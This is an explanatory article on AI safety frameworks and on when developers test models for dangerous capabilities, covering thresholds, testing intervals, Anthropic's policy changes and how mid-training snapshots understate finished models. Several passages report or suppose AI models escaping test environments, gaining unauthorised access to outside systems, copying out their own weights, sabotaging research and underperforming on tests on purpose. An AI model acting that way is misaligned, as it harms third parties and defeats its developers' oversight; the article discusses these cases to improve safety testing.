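# Triggering AI safeguards by testing during training, leading indicators and forecasts

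## Capability thresholds and the limits of testing before release

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which an AI model requires stronger safeguards. A common example is a model that could significantly help someone with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon. Developers set their thresholds in safety frameworks, which are published policies that set out which capabilities require which safeguards and how the company will check for those capabilities. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published the earliest frameworks in late 2023. More than a dozen companies had followed by June 2025, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which both firms belong. The research organisation GovAI says in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that California's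 SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act are based partly on these frameworks.

Safeguards triggered by a capability threshold depend on someone noticing that a model has reached it. Companies have mostly checked for this shortly before release, which is the right time for some dangers but much too late for others.

### From promise to decision

Holden Karnofsky calls such a promise an if-then commitment. He worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. His *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if it needs time to put them there. The commitment is meaningful only if there is a test for X and a person with the authority to act on the result.

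Karnofsky gives the example of a model that can coach a malicious person through making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The person has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, but no deep expertise. A model counts as having this capability if its coaching would give such a person a better than 10 percent chance of success. Its developer may then offer it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy the model, or even keep it, until it can.

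Evaluators cannot directly test whether novices could build a biological weapon with a model's help, so they use approximations. They can set laboratory tasks that use a harmless substitute for the pathogen, though this is slow and expensive. They can have a human expert play the part of a future model over Slack, find out where advice helps most, and turn the transcripts into automated questions. The cheapest approach, and the most common when Karnofsky wrote, is to ask the model chemistry and biology questions that are strictly easier than building the weapon.

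A model that fails an easy test can hardly serve as an expert adviser, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Easy tests were therefore good enough while models failed them. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of its threshold for automating AI research, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the judgement had become more subjective than it would like. Cybersecurity tests have the same problem. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes frontier models scoring so high on routine cyber tests that the tests no longer measure much.

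Developers could have based their commitments on training compute or risk instead of capability. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is easy to count, but better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less of it. A limit on risk itself, such as the probability of a given number of deaths, would be closest to what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate that risk reliably. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* presents capability as the compromise between the two, and most frameworks have adopted it.

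In most frameworks, as the Frontier Model Forum describes them, when a model crosses a capability threshold, the company then judges whether the model, with its safeguards added, is safe enough to deploy or to train further. How firmly that judgement binds the company varies, and it has changed over time. Anthropic's first policy, as GovAI recounts, promised a pause in development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready before the next level. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective since July, separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends to the whole industry, and states that the company cannot commit to the industry-wide list unilaterally. Anthropic's reason is that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. The lack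 of a unilateral commitment limits what any trigger (an observation or forecast that, under a stated rule, sets off deeper testing or stronger safeguards) can achieve, because earlier warning helps only where the company has bound itself to act on it.

### Where the test falls in a model's life

Pre-training is the first stage of training a model. Over weeks or months, the developer runs enormous quantities of text and other data through the model and adjusts its weights so that it learns to predict what comes next. Engineers save copies of the weights along the way, partly so that a crash does not lose the whole run, and call each copy a "checkpoint". People who write about policy use the same word for a point that a model may not pass until someone has approved it. "Testing at a checkpoint" can therefore mean testing a half-trained model or a finished one that is awaiting approval. "Snapshot"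 is a clearer word for the saved copy, and "pre-release test" is a clearer term for the evaluation before approval.

After pre-training, developers begin post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a raw model into a usable one. Their staff may then use the model for tasks ranging from writing code to running research before the developers release it to customers. Its capabilities continue to change after release because developers fine-tune it further, connect it to new tools and build it into larger systems, and users find better ways to prompt it.

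Developers run pre-release tests between post-training and release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* places tests of a model's maximum capabilities after instruction fine-tuning, when the model is generally at its strongest, and before the developer adds guardrails that would make it refuse. Tests of the guardrails come afterwards, and the Forum advises repeating them whenever the developer changes the data mix, adds a tool or fine-tunes again. Pre-release test results may therefore no longer hold once the developer makes such changes.

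The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) estimates that comparing a model with earlier ones on automated benchmarks takes days. It estimates a few days to a couple of weeks for a closer look at whether the model removes a specific obstacle to causing harm, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill, and longer if testers find something worrying. This schedule does not require developers to test a model before using it internally.

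### What can go wrong before the test

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, centres on that gap. It starts by comparing pre-release testing of AI models with crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys. Testing before sale makes sense for those products because the main danger is to the customer, but a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still on the developer's own computers.

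Thieves may take the weights before launch, and testing just before release does little about a theft that has already happened. Employees may secretly misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons. The model may also pursue goals that nobody intended. METR gives the examples of sabotaging further AI research and copying its own weights out of the company, and thinks such behaviour could occur even during training. METR points out that society secures dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology before they are deployed, and it wants the same for AI that could build advanced bioweapons or automate AI research.

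The most useful part of the argument is in a footnote on reversibility. A company can end the danger from a model's use by withdrawing it from customers or telling staff to stop using it. Stopping a training run doesn't end the danger of theft, because the weights still exist and somebody can still steal them. Safeguards are therefore needed at different times. Filters on what customers can ask may wait until the model has customers, but protection against theft has to be ready by the time the model would be dangerous if stolen.

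The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes nearly the same distinction. It says that misuse by people with few resources usually becomes a serious concern only once a model is widely deployed, so developers can address it close to release. It lists some abilities as possible exceptions: acting autonomously, deceiving evaluators, and being especially useful to a sophisticated adversary who might steal the weights.

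METR was reasoning about what could happen, without an actual incident to cite, but incidents followed in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their test environment and compromised another company's systems, as CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recounts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concerns cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computers while running without their cyber safeguards for evaluation. These cases support METR's main point, because the harm did not come through a public product. They also complicate the conclusion that developers should simply test more and sooner, because the models did the damage during testing.

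### Why keep a test before release

METR considers pre-release testing probably necessary but insufficient, and asks companies to keep doing it.

One advantage of testing just before release is that the test examines the finished model, with its post-training done and its tools attached. A snapshot from the middle of training tends to understate what the finished model can do, and a forecast concerns a model that does not exist yet.

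Evaluators can also test more thoroughly once than they can every week. Elicitation, or drawing out a model's full ability, takes skilled people, time and sometimes extra fine-tuning. Studies in which human novices attempt realistic tasks with a model's help are so expensive that the Frontier Model Forum doubts they are feasible for every model, let alone every snapshot. Even scheduled evaluations can fall short. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. Still, a team that tests often and in a hurry will probably skip more.

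Someone also has to decide whether to release the model, with or without evidence, so a test at that point directly informs the decision. Companies have also shown that they will hold back releases. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Such a pause addresses the risk of misuse by the general public, but by itself it does not reduce the risk of theft or internal misuse of a model that the company has already trained.

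In practice the test often falls short of this ideal. Axios reports that outside evaluators depend on companies' willingness to let them in, and that they get short testing windows and limited access. More time and better access would fix these problems with how companies run the test, but they would not let anyone know in March what a test in June will find.

### Three earlier triggers

The most direct remedy is to test during training. The developer takes snapshots of the model at intervals, which it can set by compute, by the calendar or by stage of training, and runs dangerous-capability tests on them. If a snapshot comes close to the threshold, the developer can tighten security while the run continues, or halt the run. The tests still measure the capability itself, though on an unfinished model. It is much less clear what the results imply for the finished model, and the Frontier Model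 Forum calls extrapolation from early snapshots challenging.

Developers can also watch leading indicators, which take fewer resources than a direct test or are available earlier, and which should change before the dangerous capability increases. Examples include scores on general benchmarks and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which falls as the model improves. By April 2025, some developers had begun to build dashboards that show such measures in real time. A sharp change would normally lead to closer testing, followed by safeguards if the tests confirm the concern. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends that developers investigate unexpectedly low scores, since these may mean that the test is broken or that the model is underperforming on purpose. It acknowledges that nobody can yet reliably say how a given gain on a benchmark translates into real-world ability.

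Acting on a forecast goes further, because it requires no measurement of the model in question. The developer estimates from past trends and its own plans that a coming model will cross the threshold, and starts work on the safeguards now. OpenAI's 2023 framework, in a passage that Karnofsky quotes, applied its security requirements to risk levels that the company had reached or was "forecasted to reach". A forecast gives a company time to put safeguards in place, whereas it could not hire a security team in the two weeks between a test and a launch. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky describes the original purpose of these policies as a forcing function that would make companies work urgently on safeguards, which a deadline can only do if the company knows about it in advance. The weakness of this approach is that nobody can check the forecast until the model exists.

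### False alarms and late triggers

Any of these methods can fail in two ways. A false alarm goes off when the model is not near the threshold, so the developer pays for safeguards or holds back a useful model unnecessarily. A late trigger goes off after the model has crossed the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum mentions both "premature investment in safeguards" and delayed protection.

Whether a safeguard is triggered too late depends on the danger it is meant to prevent. A hypothetical model crosses a weapons threshold in week 10 of training, and staff begin using it in week 20. The pre-release test results arrive in week 23, which is before the launch planned for week 24 but after three weeks of use by staff.

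| Danger | Begins in | When the pre-release test reports |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of dangerous weights | Week 10 | 13 weeks late |
| Misuse by staff | Week 20 | 3 weeks late |
| Misuse by customers | Week 24 | 1 week early |

A snapshot test in week 8 that found the model close to the threshold would have given early warning for all three. If the security work takes six months, though, that warning comes too late to protect the weights unless the developer stops training. Only a forecast made before the run began would have given the developer enough time to do the work without stopping. If the same week-8 test had given a warning for a model that was going to finish far below the threshold, the developer would have spent six months on unnecessary security work.

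Setting a trigger to go off sooner makes late triggers rarer but false alarms more common. Only better evidence reduces both. Late triggers are harder to correct, because a company can relax an unnecessary safeguard but cannot recall stolen weights. This is a reason to accept some false alarms, but it is harder to decide how many, because the errors are difficult to count afterwards. If nothing goes wrong after safeguards are applied early, they may have been unnecessary or they may have prevented harm. A company that applies them late may also never learn that it was late if no harm follows.

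Developers can combine these methods. They can use forecasts to decide when to start the slow work on security, indicators to choose which training runs to watch closely, and snapshot tests to monitor those runs until they use the pre-release test to decide whether to launch. METR recommends such a combination, with a test before widespread internal use as the minimum. Anthropic has moved some way towards this with a review process before internal deployment, which its *Risk Report* (2026) covers. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes legislation with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. These include testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, and limits on the speed of development.

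Sometimes an earlier trigger replaces the full test. Developers typically skip the full test for models they expect to stay well below the frontier on general benchmarks, and the Frontier Model Forum regards early screening as sufficient evidence in those cases. A developer may also, as a precaution, install safeguards strong enough for any plausible test result and finish the detailed tests during a limited release. Those tests then determine only whether the safeguards can be removed.

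## Testing at intervals of compute, time or training stage

Developers can't thoroughly test every snapshot of a model during training, so safety frameworks have set testing intervals based on growth in training compute, calendar time, or the stage of training.

The interval limits how far a model can go past a threshold before anyone notices. Under a three-month rule, a model that crosses the threshold the day after a test goes undetected for almost three months. If the crossing is equally likely on any day, the average delay is six weeks, plus however long the next test takes. Under a rule that requires a test at every fourfold increase in compute, the model may have been trained with almost four times the compute of the last version that passed.

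### Three clocks

Rules that schedule tests by compute use multiples because capability tends to rise with each multiplication of compute. Going from one unit to four improves a model roughly as much as going from four to sixteen. Under these rules, tests come more often when a developer scales up quickly and stop when nobody is training. The rules also don't trigger a test when a model improves without much extra training, such as through better prompting, new tools or a round of fine-tuning.

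Calendar rules exist mainly to catch those gains. In the version of its policy that took effect in May 2025, Anthropic measured them in months because it did "not yet have a metric" for their impact. This is a crude measure, since six months of little development count the same as six months of intensive reinforcement learning.

A stage rule puts tests at fixed points in a model's development, for instance after pre-training, after instruction tuning and before staff start using the model. Microsoft's framework schedules its first assessments roughly this way. Stages are easy to plan around, and they allow fair comparisons between models because each is tested at the same stage. But a stage can be any length, so if pre-training takes eight months, a rule that only requires tests between stages leaves the model untested during that time.

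### How developers estimate effective compute

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms and data. Anthropic defined it in 2023 as roughly the compute that a model would have needed if training techniques had not improved. Under its current policy, for example, Anthropic treats a threefold increase in compute combined with a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency as a ninefold "effective scaleup".

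Developers can't measure effective compute directly, so they infer it from how well a model performs. In outline, they train a series of increasingly large models with one fixed recipe and record each model's loss, which is its average error in predicting a set of test data. They fit a curve relating loss to training compute. Then they measure the new model's loss on the same data and use the curve to estimate how much compute the fixed recipe would have needed to match it.

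The curve is usually close to a power law, L = E + A·C^(−α). Here L is the loss, C is compute, E is the error that no amount of training removes, and A and α are constants fitted to the data. If the old model has loss L₀ and the new one L₁, the multiple of effective compute between them is

K = ((L₀ − E) / (L₁ − E))^(1/α)

Because of the exponent 1/α, small errors in measuring the loss can produce large errors in this estimate. With an illustrative α of 0.05, a fourfold increase in effective compute lowers the removable part of the loss by only about 7 percent. An error of 1 percent in measuring that part changes K by about 22 percent, so a true 4x could be estimated as 3.3x or 4.9x.

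The result also depends on the test data. In 2023 Anthropic gave loss on a test set as its example, but by 2025 it planned to use a weighted mix of datasets relevant to its capability thresholds, such as coding and science. This is an improvement, since a model could get much better at coding while barely improving at general text prediction. However, it also makes a model's effective compute depend on how the datasets are weighted. The policy specifies neither the weighting nor the baseline model, so an outsider could not have worked out whether a given model had passed 4x. Anthropic called the measurement an open research question and said it might switch to another metric.

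The 2025 definition is limited to the performance of a *pretrained* model, so only the time-based testing interval accounts for gains from post-training. The more of a model's ability comes from post-training, the less useful compute intervals are for deciding when to test.

### Anthropic's intervals from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required tests for the next level of dangerous capability after every 4x increase in effective compute, including in the middle of a training run, and also every three months. The company worried that a run could easily overshoot a threshold it meant to stay below, because models come in discrete sizes and testing a half-trained one takes effort. Frequent tests limited the overshoot, and a 6x safety buffer was meant to leave room for training to continue during testing.

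The policy also set out what Anthropic would do after a positive result. If the stronger security measures were ready, it would switch them on before continuing. If they weren't, it would pause training and investigate whether the test had been too cautious. If the model had already passed the next level, the company would lock down the weights at once, and its chief executive and head of security, among others, would consider whether to delete them. A review would follow, and the policy suggested more frequent testing as one remedy. For higher levels of risk, it raised the possibility of testing at every 2x.

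About a year later, in October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. In response, it doubled the calendar interval to six months and kept the 4x rule. It explained that the extra days had let its teams draw out more of the model's ability, and that it wanted to avoid rushed work. In the changelog of its current policy, Anthropic says more bluntly that the three-month schedule forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones and over better methods.

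This argument is reasonable. A test that fails to draw out a capability will fail again three months later, and two good tests a year are more useful than four bad ones. But Anthropic could have kept a simple test every three months and added a more thorough one every six. Its own 2023 policy allowed for a simple multiple-choice test first, with more demanding tests only if the model did well.

The revised policy also split testing into two stages, but in a slightly different way. A preliminary assessment established whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment. Anthropic defined this as either a 4x increase in effective compute, measured on automated tests in risky fields, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. The company promised to make preliminary assessments "routinely", without specifying how often. Once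 a model met either condition, Anthropic aimed to finish the full tests and the decision based on them within about a month. If an improvement came just after one round of full tests, about seven months could therefore pass before the next decision.

The pace of progress would have determined which condition came first. At the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's illustration, effective compute takes about seven and a half months to grow fourfold, so the six-month rule would usually have triggered the test. If progress were twice as fast, which Anthropic defines as two years' growth in one, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year and pass 4x in less than four months, so the compute rule would trigger the test first. Having both rules makes sense because the six-month rule guarantees a minimum frequency of testing, and the compute rule brings tests forward when the developer speeds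 up.

Two other provisions from this period deserve more attention than they got. The first let the executive responsible for the policy limit a model just below a threshold to less than 4x further growth until stronger security was in place. Testing intervals should shorten in this way as the danger gets nearer, although the policy left the decision to one person's discretion. The second provision applied after Anthropic found that a model needed stronger security that was not yet ready. Anthropic would then monitor its other pre-training runs and pause any that matched that model's effective compute. This comparison takes little effort, and a company can make it continuously.

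### Version 3 and the move to scheduled reports

The February 2026 rewrite of the policy removed both the 4x rule and the six-month rule. Anthropic has amended the policy several times since, and on 2 December 2026 it still listed version 3.4, from July, as current. That version sets a schedule for publication but no interval for testing a model during training.

Anthropic now promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication. It covers every publicly available model and any internal model that the company has determined to pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than the models in earlier reports. Those internal models include, at a minimum, any that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

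Two events call for a separate analysis between reports. The first is the public release of a model significantly more capable than those whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public. The second is a determination by Anthropic that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks, which starts a 30-day deadline for the analysis. Without this second rule, a model that staff began using the day after one report's coverage date might not appear in a report for about seven months.

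The 30 days start only when the company itself judges that a model already in use has crossed a threshold. The hypothetical model described earlier crosses a weapons threshold in week 10 of training and goes to staff in week 20. The internal rule covers misalignment and automated research, so it may not apply to a weapons threshold. If the model had instead crossed a misalignment or automated research threshold in week 10, and Anthropic had recognised this on the first day of internal use, Anthropic's analysis could still come out in week 24, fourteen weeks after the model became dangerous.

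Anthropic rewrote the policy because of the incentives it created, as well as its worry about less careful competitors. GovAI explains that under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a high threshold would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic a motive not to declare it. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has also argued that the most demanding security standards are not currently achievable. If he is right, triggering those standards would in practice have meant stopping work.

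These are good reasons to reconsider what happens after a positive test, but much weaker reasons to stop scheduling tests. Anthropic could have dropped the promise to pause and still committed to testing at every 4x increase and publishing the results. In the policy, the company comes closest to explaining the change when it says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a threshold has been passed. But a company can set the date of a test without deciding its contents, as Anthropic did between 2024 and 2026.

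Researchers at GovAI were rather negative about version 3 at first but warmed to it. They had doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would break. They also welcome the coverage of internal models, which they say no other frontier company provides in a structured way. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and is significantly redacted. Anthropic has since loosened that condition a little. In April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, the power to request an outside review.

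In its August 2026 report under the new system, Anthropic disclosed two unreleased successors to Claude Mythos 5, the more capable of which its staff were already using heavily, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). A schedule of tests with no duty to publish might never have revealed this. The company also raised its estimate of one category of risk from "very low" to "low", citing a series of cybersecurity incidents involving its models. This supports letting incidents trigger a review regardless of the schedule.

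Anthropic tests more than its current policy requires. Its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes testing several snapshots and looking at the trend across them. This is close to what the 2023 policy required, but the company can now stop without breaking a commitment.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU

The other two early frameworks used different multiples. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled and after any major algorithmic breakthrough. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every 6x increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. None of the three companies derived its multiple from evidence about how quickly dangerous capabilities emerge, and the spread from 2x to 6x suggests that little such evidence was available.

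OpenAI and Google DeepMind both moved away from fixed multiples of compute in 2025. Google DeepMind's February revision described evaluating its most powerful models "regularly", with alert levels set low enough to give notice before the next round. OpenAI's April revision tied testing mainly to deployment, including the internal deployment of agents that substantially advance the frontier. Anthropic kept its 4x rule for about another year.

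Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers that sign the safety chapter agree to run lighter evaluations at trigger points throughout a model's life. They may define these points by time, training compute or stage of development, among other things. They must also complete a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market. The Code doesn't set a compute multiple or a number of months for the lighter evaluations. Signatories must document and justify their trigger points, so the Code's effect on testing during training depends on how hard regulators question weak schedules.

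Regulators have been more specific about reports. GovAI notes that California's SB-53 requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, and finds Anthropic's Risk Reports broadly consistent with that law and the EU Code. Like those Risk Reports, a quarterly report to a government can cover a model in use without requiring anyone to have tested it during training.

### How the rules work in one long run

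Suppose a developer trains a model for eight months at a steady rate and ends with 16 times the effective compute of its predecessor, the last fully tested model. The run adds twice the predecessor's effective compute every month, so it reaches 2x after one month, 4x after two, 8x after four and 16x at the end.

| Rule | Months in which a test falls due | Longest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Every 2x | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 4 months |
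| Every 4x | 2, 8 | 6 months |
| Every 6x | 3 | 5 months, to the end of the run |
| Every 3 months | 3, 6 | 3 months |
| Every 6 months | 6 | 6 months |

The 4x rule requires no test between month 2 and month 8, when the run uses three quarters of its compute. A 2x rule adds a test at month 4 but none during the last half of the run. Under a 6x rule, the developer tests only at month 3, because the next test would come at 36x. Compute accumulates steadily while the multiples get further apart, so the tests cluster at the start of the run, when the model is weakest.

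A compute interval limits how much stronger the model can get between tests. If each multiplication of compute brings a similar gain in capability, the step from 4x to 16x is no bigger than the step from 1x to 4x, so the tests are evenly spaced by capability. But the risk of theft grows with the time that dangerous weights spend under weak security, and a calendar interval limits that time. Suppose the model crosses a threshold at 5x, halfway through the third month. The next test would come five and a half months later under the 4x rule, six weeks later under the 2x rule, and two weeks later under the three-month rule.

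The calendar rows assume that months of pre-training count. Anthropic's 2023 wording, which required an evaluation every three months during training and fine-tuning, can be read that way. The 2024 wording is harder to read that way, because it counted months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements, and a pre-training run accumulates none. Under a literal reading of the 2024 wording, only the 4x rule applied to this run.

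Both kinds of interval rely on capability rising fairly smoothly, so that a clean result at 4x is some evidence about capability at 6x. In October 2024 Anthropic judged the risk from its unproven safety buffer to be minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. But Anthropic lists among the limitations of its August 2026 report the possibility that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". If a capability can appear suddenly, a clean test offers little reassurance about the following months, and only a shorter gap between tests helps.

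### Models that keep learning after release

All these schedules assume that the developer eventually stops training, tests the model and releases it with its weights frozen, so that it learns nothing from its users until the next version. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives an imaginary example where this assumption fails, a coding assistant whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. A developer can delete a chatbot's stored memory of past conversations, but nobody knows how to reliably remove one harmful lesson from a model's weights.

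Such a model's behavior can drift away from its test results even if no one attacks it. It might pick up hacking techniques from security researchers discussing them for legitimate reasons. Its refusals might also weaken, because most people who argue with a refusal are annoyed developers with honest purposes, and a model that learns from user satisfaction will gradually learn to give in. The weights that hold its safety training keep changing, and nothing protects that training.

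Testing at intervals of compute or training stage doesn't work for a model that keeps learning after deployment. Each update uses very little compute, so the model may change a great deal without coming close to a 4x increase. Deployment is also its last stage and has no end, so no later stage can trigger a test. Tests can still be scheduled by time, but a six-month-old result describes an earlier version of the model. Constant testing would shorten that gap, but the model might learn from the tests and get better at passing them.

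Oxford AIGI suggests measuring how far a model has drifted from the version its developer tested. The developer would have to keep the model within a set distance of that version, and exceeding that distance would automatically trigger a new evaluation. Choosing the distance is difficult because a small change in weights can cause a large change in behaviour. Researchers might instead check, after each batch of updates, whether the internal mechanisms behind the model's refusals are still intact. This check could be quick enough to run continually, but current methods for studying a model's internals are designed for models that aren't changing.

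Learning of this kind had not reached frontier models by January 2026, and Oxford AIGI thought it was still fairly far off. A developer could also avoid much of the problem by collecting what the model would have learned, applying it in batches and testing the model as a new version after each batch. Companies already update their models in roughly this way. The drawback is that a user who corrects the assistant has to wait for the next version before it stops making the same mistake.

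## What a snapshot taken during training shows and misses

A snapshot usually scores lower than the finished model, partly because it has seen less data and partly because developers leave some of the most productive steps until late. Near the end of pre-training, they lower the learning rate and often bring in better data. They then teach the model to follow instructions and use tools, strengthen its reasoning with reinforcement learning, and adjust the software around it. A snapshot from the middle of pre-training has been through none of these steps. If it scores 30 percent on a dangerous-capability test, the finished model will probably score higher, but it is hard to estimate how much higher.

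### Before the learning rate comes down

The learning rate sets how far each batch of training data can move a model's weights. A high rate speeds up learning, but the weights keep jumping around good values instead of settling on them. Many developers therefore keep the rate high for most of a run and lower it towards the end. Snapshots taken while the rate is high are noisy, so their scores fluctuate from one to the next.

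A developer can find out what a snapshot would score at a lower learning rate by training a copy of it for a while as the rate falls. This is accurate but takes a lot of compute. A method that takes less is to average the weights of several recent snapshots, which cancels much of the noise. *WSM* (2025) derives a theoretical link between such averaging and a falling learning rate.

Researchers at ByteDance tested averaging snapshots in *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025). They split a training run in two after 1.4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and trained each branch on another 250 billion, one at a constant learning rate and the other at a falling rate. Averaged snapshots from the constant-rate branch outperformed both branches at first and later roughly matched the falling-rate branch. In other runs, averaging raised scores on HumanEval, a set of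 short programming problems, from 31.1 to 36.6 in a smaller model and from 54.3 to 61.6 in a larger one.

The chip company NVIDIA found a smaller gain across a wider range of tests. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a training run of 25 trillion tokens in which the learning rate fell over the last 5 trillion. While the rate was high, averaging snapshots added 2 to 4 points to the mean score on 12 benchmarks. This slightly overstates the gain, because NVIDIA tried three averages each time and kept the best. The gain had almost vanished by the end of the run, as expected if averaging imitates the effect of lowering the learning rate. NVIDIA estimates that averaging could replace separate test runs that use up to 16 percent of the pre-training compute.

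Averaging snapshots works less well early and late in training. At 204 billion tokens, ByteDance's researchers got worse results from averaging widely spaced snapshots than from using the latest one alone, because the weights were still changing too much. Once the learning rate has fallen, there is little noise left to remove. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that several averages tried at that stage gave no decisive improvement.

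Averaging also can't add knowledge from data the model hasn't seen yet, and developers often save their best data for last. *How2Everything* (2026), which tests how well models write step-by-step instructions, gives scores for snapshots of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The 1-billion-parameter version scored 1.51 about 60 percent of the way through its main pre-training and 1.59 at the end. After mid-training, a short further stage that typically uses higher-quality data, it scored 6.39. The earlier scores were nearly flat, so extrapolating from them would have missed this jump. The scores are very low and the model is tiny, so the fourfold increase is not a guide to frontier models. But the jump is still relevant to safeguards, because many weapons tests examine something close to the ability to write usable instructions.

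### Instructions, tools and scaffolding

A model that has only been pre-trained continues text, so it may follow a question with another question instead of an answer. Testers can get around this by putting a few solved examples in the prompt. This works well enough for multiple-choice tests, but much less well for long tasks in which the model has to plan, call tools and react to the results. The Frontier Model Forum warns that developers may learn little from running a benchmark on an early-stage model before fine-tuning.

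Two open models, Nemotron 3 Super and the Allen Institute's 32-billion-parameter model in *Olmo 3* (2025), give an idea of the whole gap between the end of pre-training and release.

| Test | Model | After pre-training | Finished model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (broad academic questions) | Nemotron 3 Super | 75.7 | 83.7 | 8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | Olmo 3 32B | 77.6 | 88.6 | 11 |
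| GPQA (graduate-level science) | Nemotron 3 Super | 60.0 | 79.2 | 19 |
| MATH (competition problems) | Olmo 3 32B | 43.8 | 96.2 | 52 |

The developers tested the early and finished versions under different conditions, so training did not produce all of these gains. But a developer who tests a snapshot faces the same difference in conditions, and would misjudge the finished model's score by about as much. The gain also varies widely between tests. A snapshot that nearly matches the finished model on academic questions may be far behind it on problems that need long reasoning, so developers can't simply apply a correction from one test to another.

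Tools and scaffolding raise scores further. Scaffolding is the software that passes instructions to a model, runs its tool calls and returns the results. With tools, the finished Nemotron model's GPQA score rose from 79.2 to 82.7. On SWE-Bench, which asks models to fix real software faults, the same weights scored 53.7, 59.2 or 60.5 depending on the scaffolding. The highest score came with OpenHands, which NVIDIA had also used for the model's reinforcement learning on programming. A snapshot that has not been trained with any scaffolding will probably lose more than the nearly seven points between the best and worst of these scores, and some of its failures will come from badly made tool calls rather than a lack of programming skill.

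### What reinforcement learning adds

*Olmo 3* reports the gain from each stage of training. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the model scored 73.5 after fine-tuning on worked examples and 76.0 after learning from pairs of better and worse answers. The first round of reinforcement learning raised the score to 76.8, and another 21 days raised it to 80.6. Reinforcement learning added less than five points because fine-tuning on worked examples had already taught the model most of what it needed. A developer who relies less on such examples could see a much larger gain from reinforcement learning.

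Early measurements of reinforcement learning are hard to use because scores don't rise steadily with compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve, in which scores rise slowly at first, then quickly, then level off. Its fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours because early results make them unstable. A snapshot from that period could make reinforcement learning seem to achieve little. Later measurements can still leave the finished model's scores uncertain. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), an S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute both fit the scores of Qwen3-14B, an open model, on five benchmarks. Only the S-shaped curve has a ceiling, so the two can fit every score measured so far and still predict different scores for the finished model.

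In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how much the result of reinforcement learning depends on the snapshot it starts from. They used chess, where a computer can check every move and small models play well enough to study. They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning, and then ran reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A snapshot's pre-training loss closely predicted its score after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of 0.93 at the lowest level of reinforcement-learning compute and 0.99 at the highest. Loss predicted the score before reinforcement learning less closely. Loss, which developers measure anyway, may therefore be a better guide to the finished model than a snapshot's poor score on a reasoning test.

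Shen and colleagues' other main result is that snapshots with more pre-training also improved faster under reinforcement learning. The same pattern appeared when they trained each of 14 snapshots of a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems. If it holds for frontier models, the gain from reinforcement learning that a developer measured on its last model will be too low an estimate for the next one. They treat the pattern as a local trend and found that it breaks down when models approach the maximum score on an easy benchmark.

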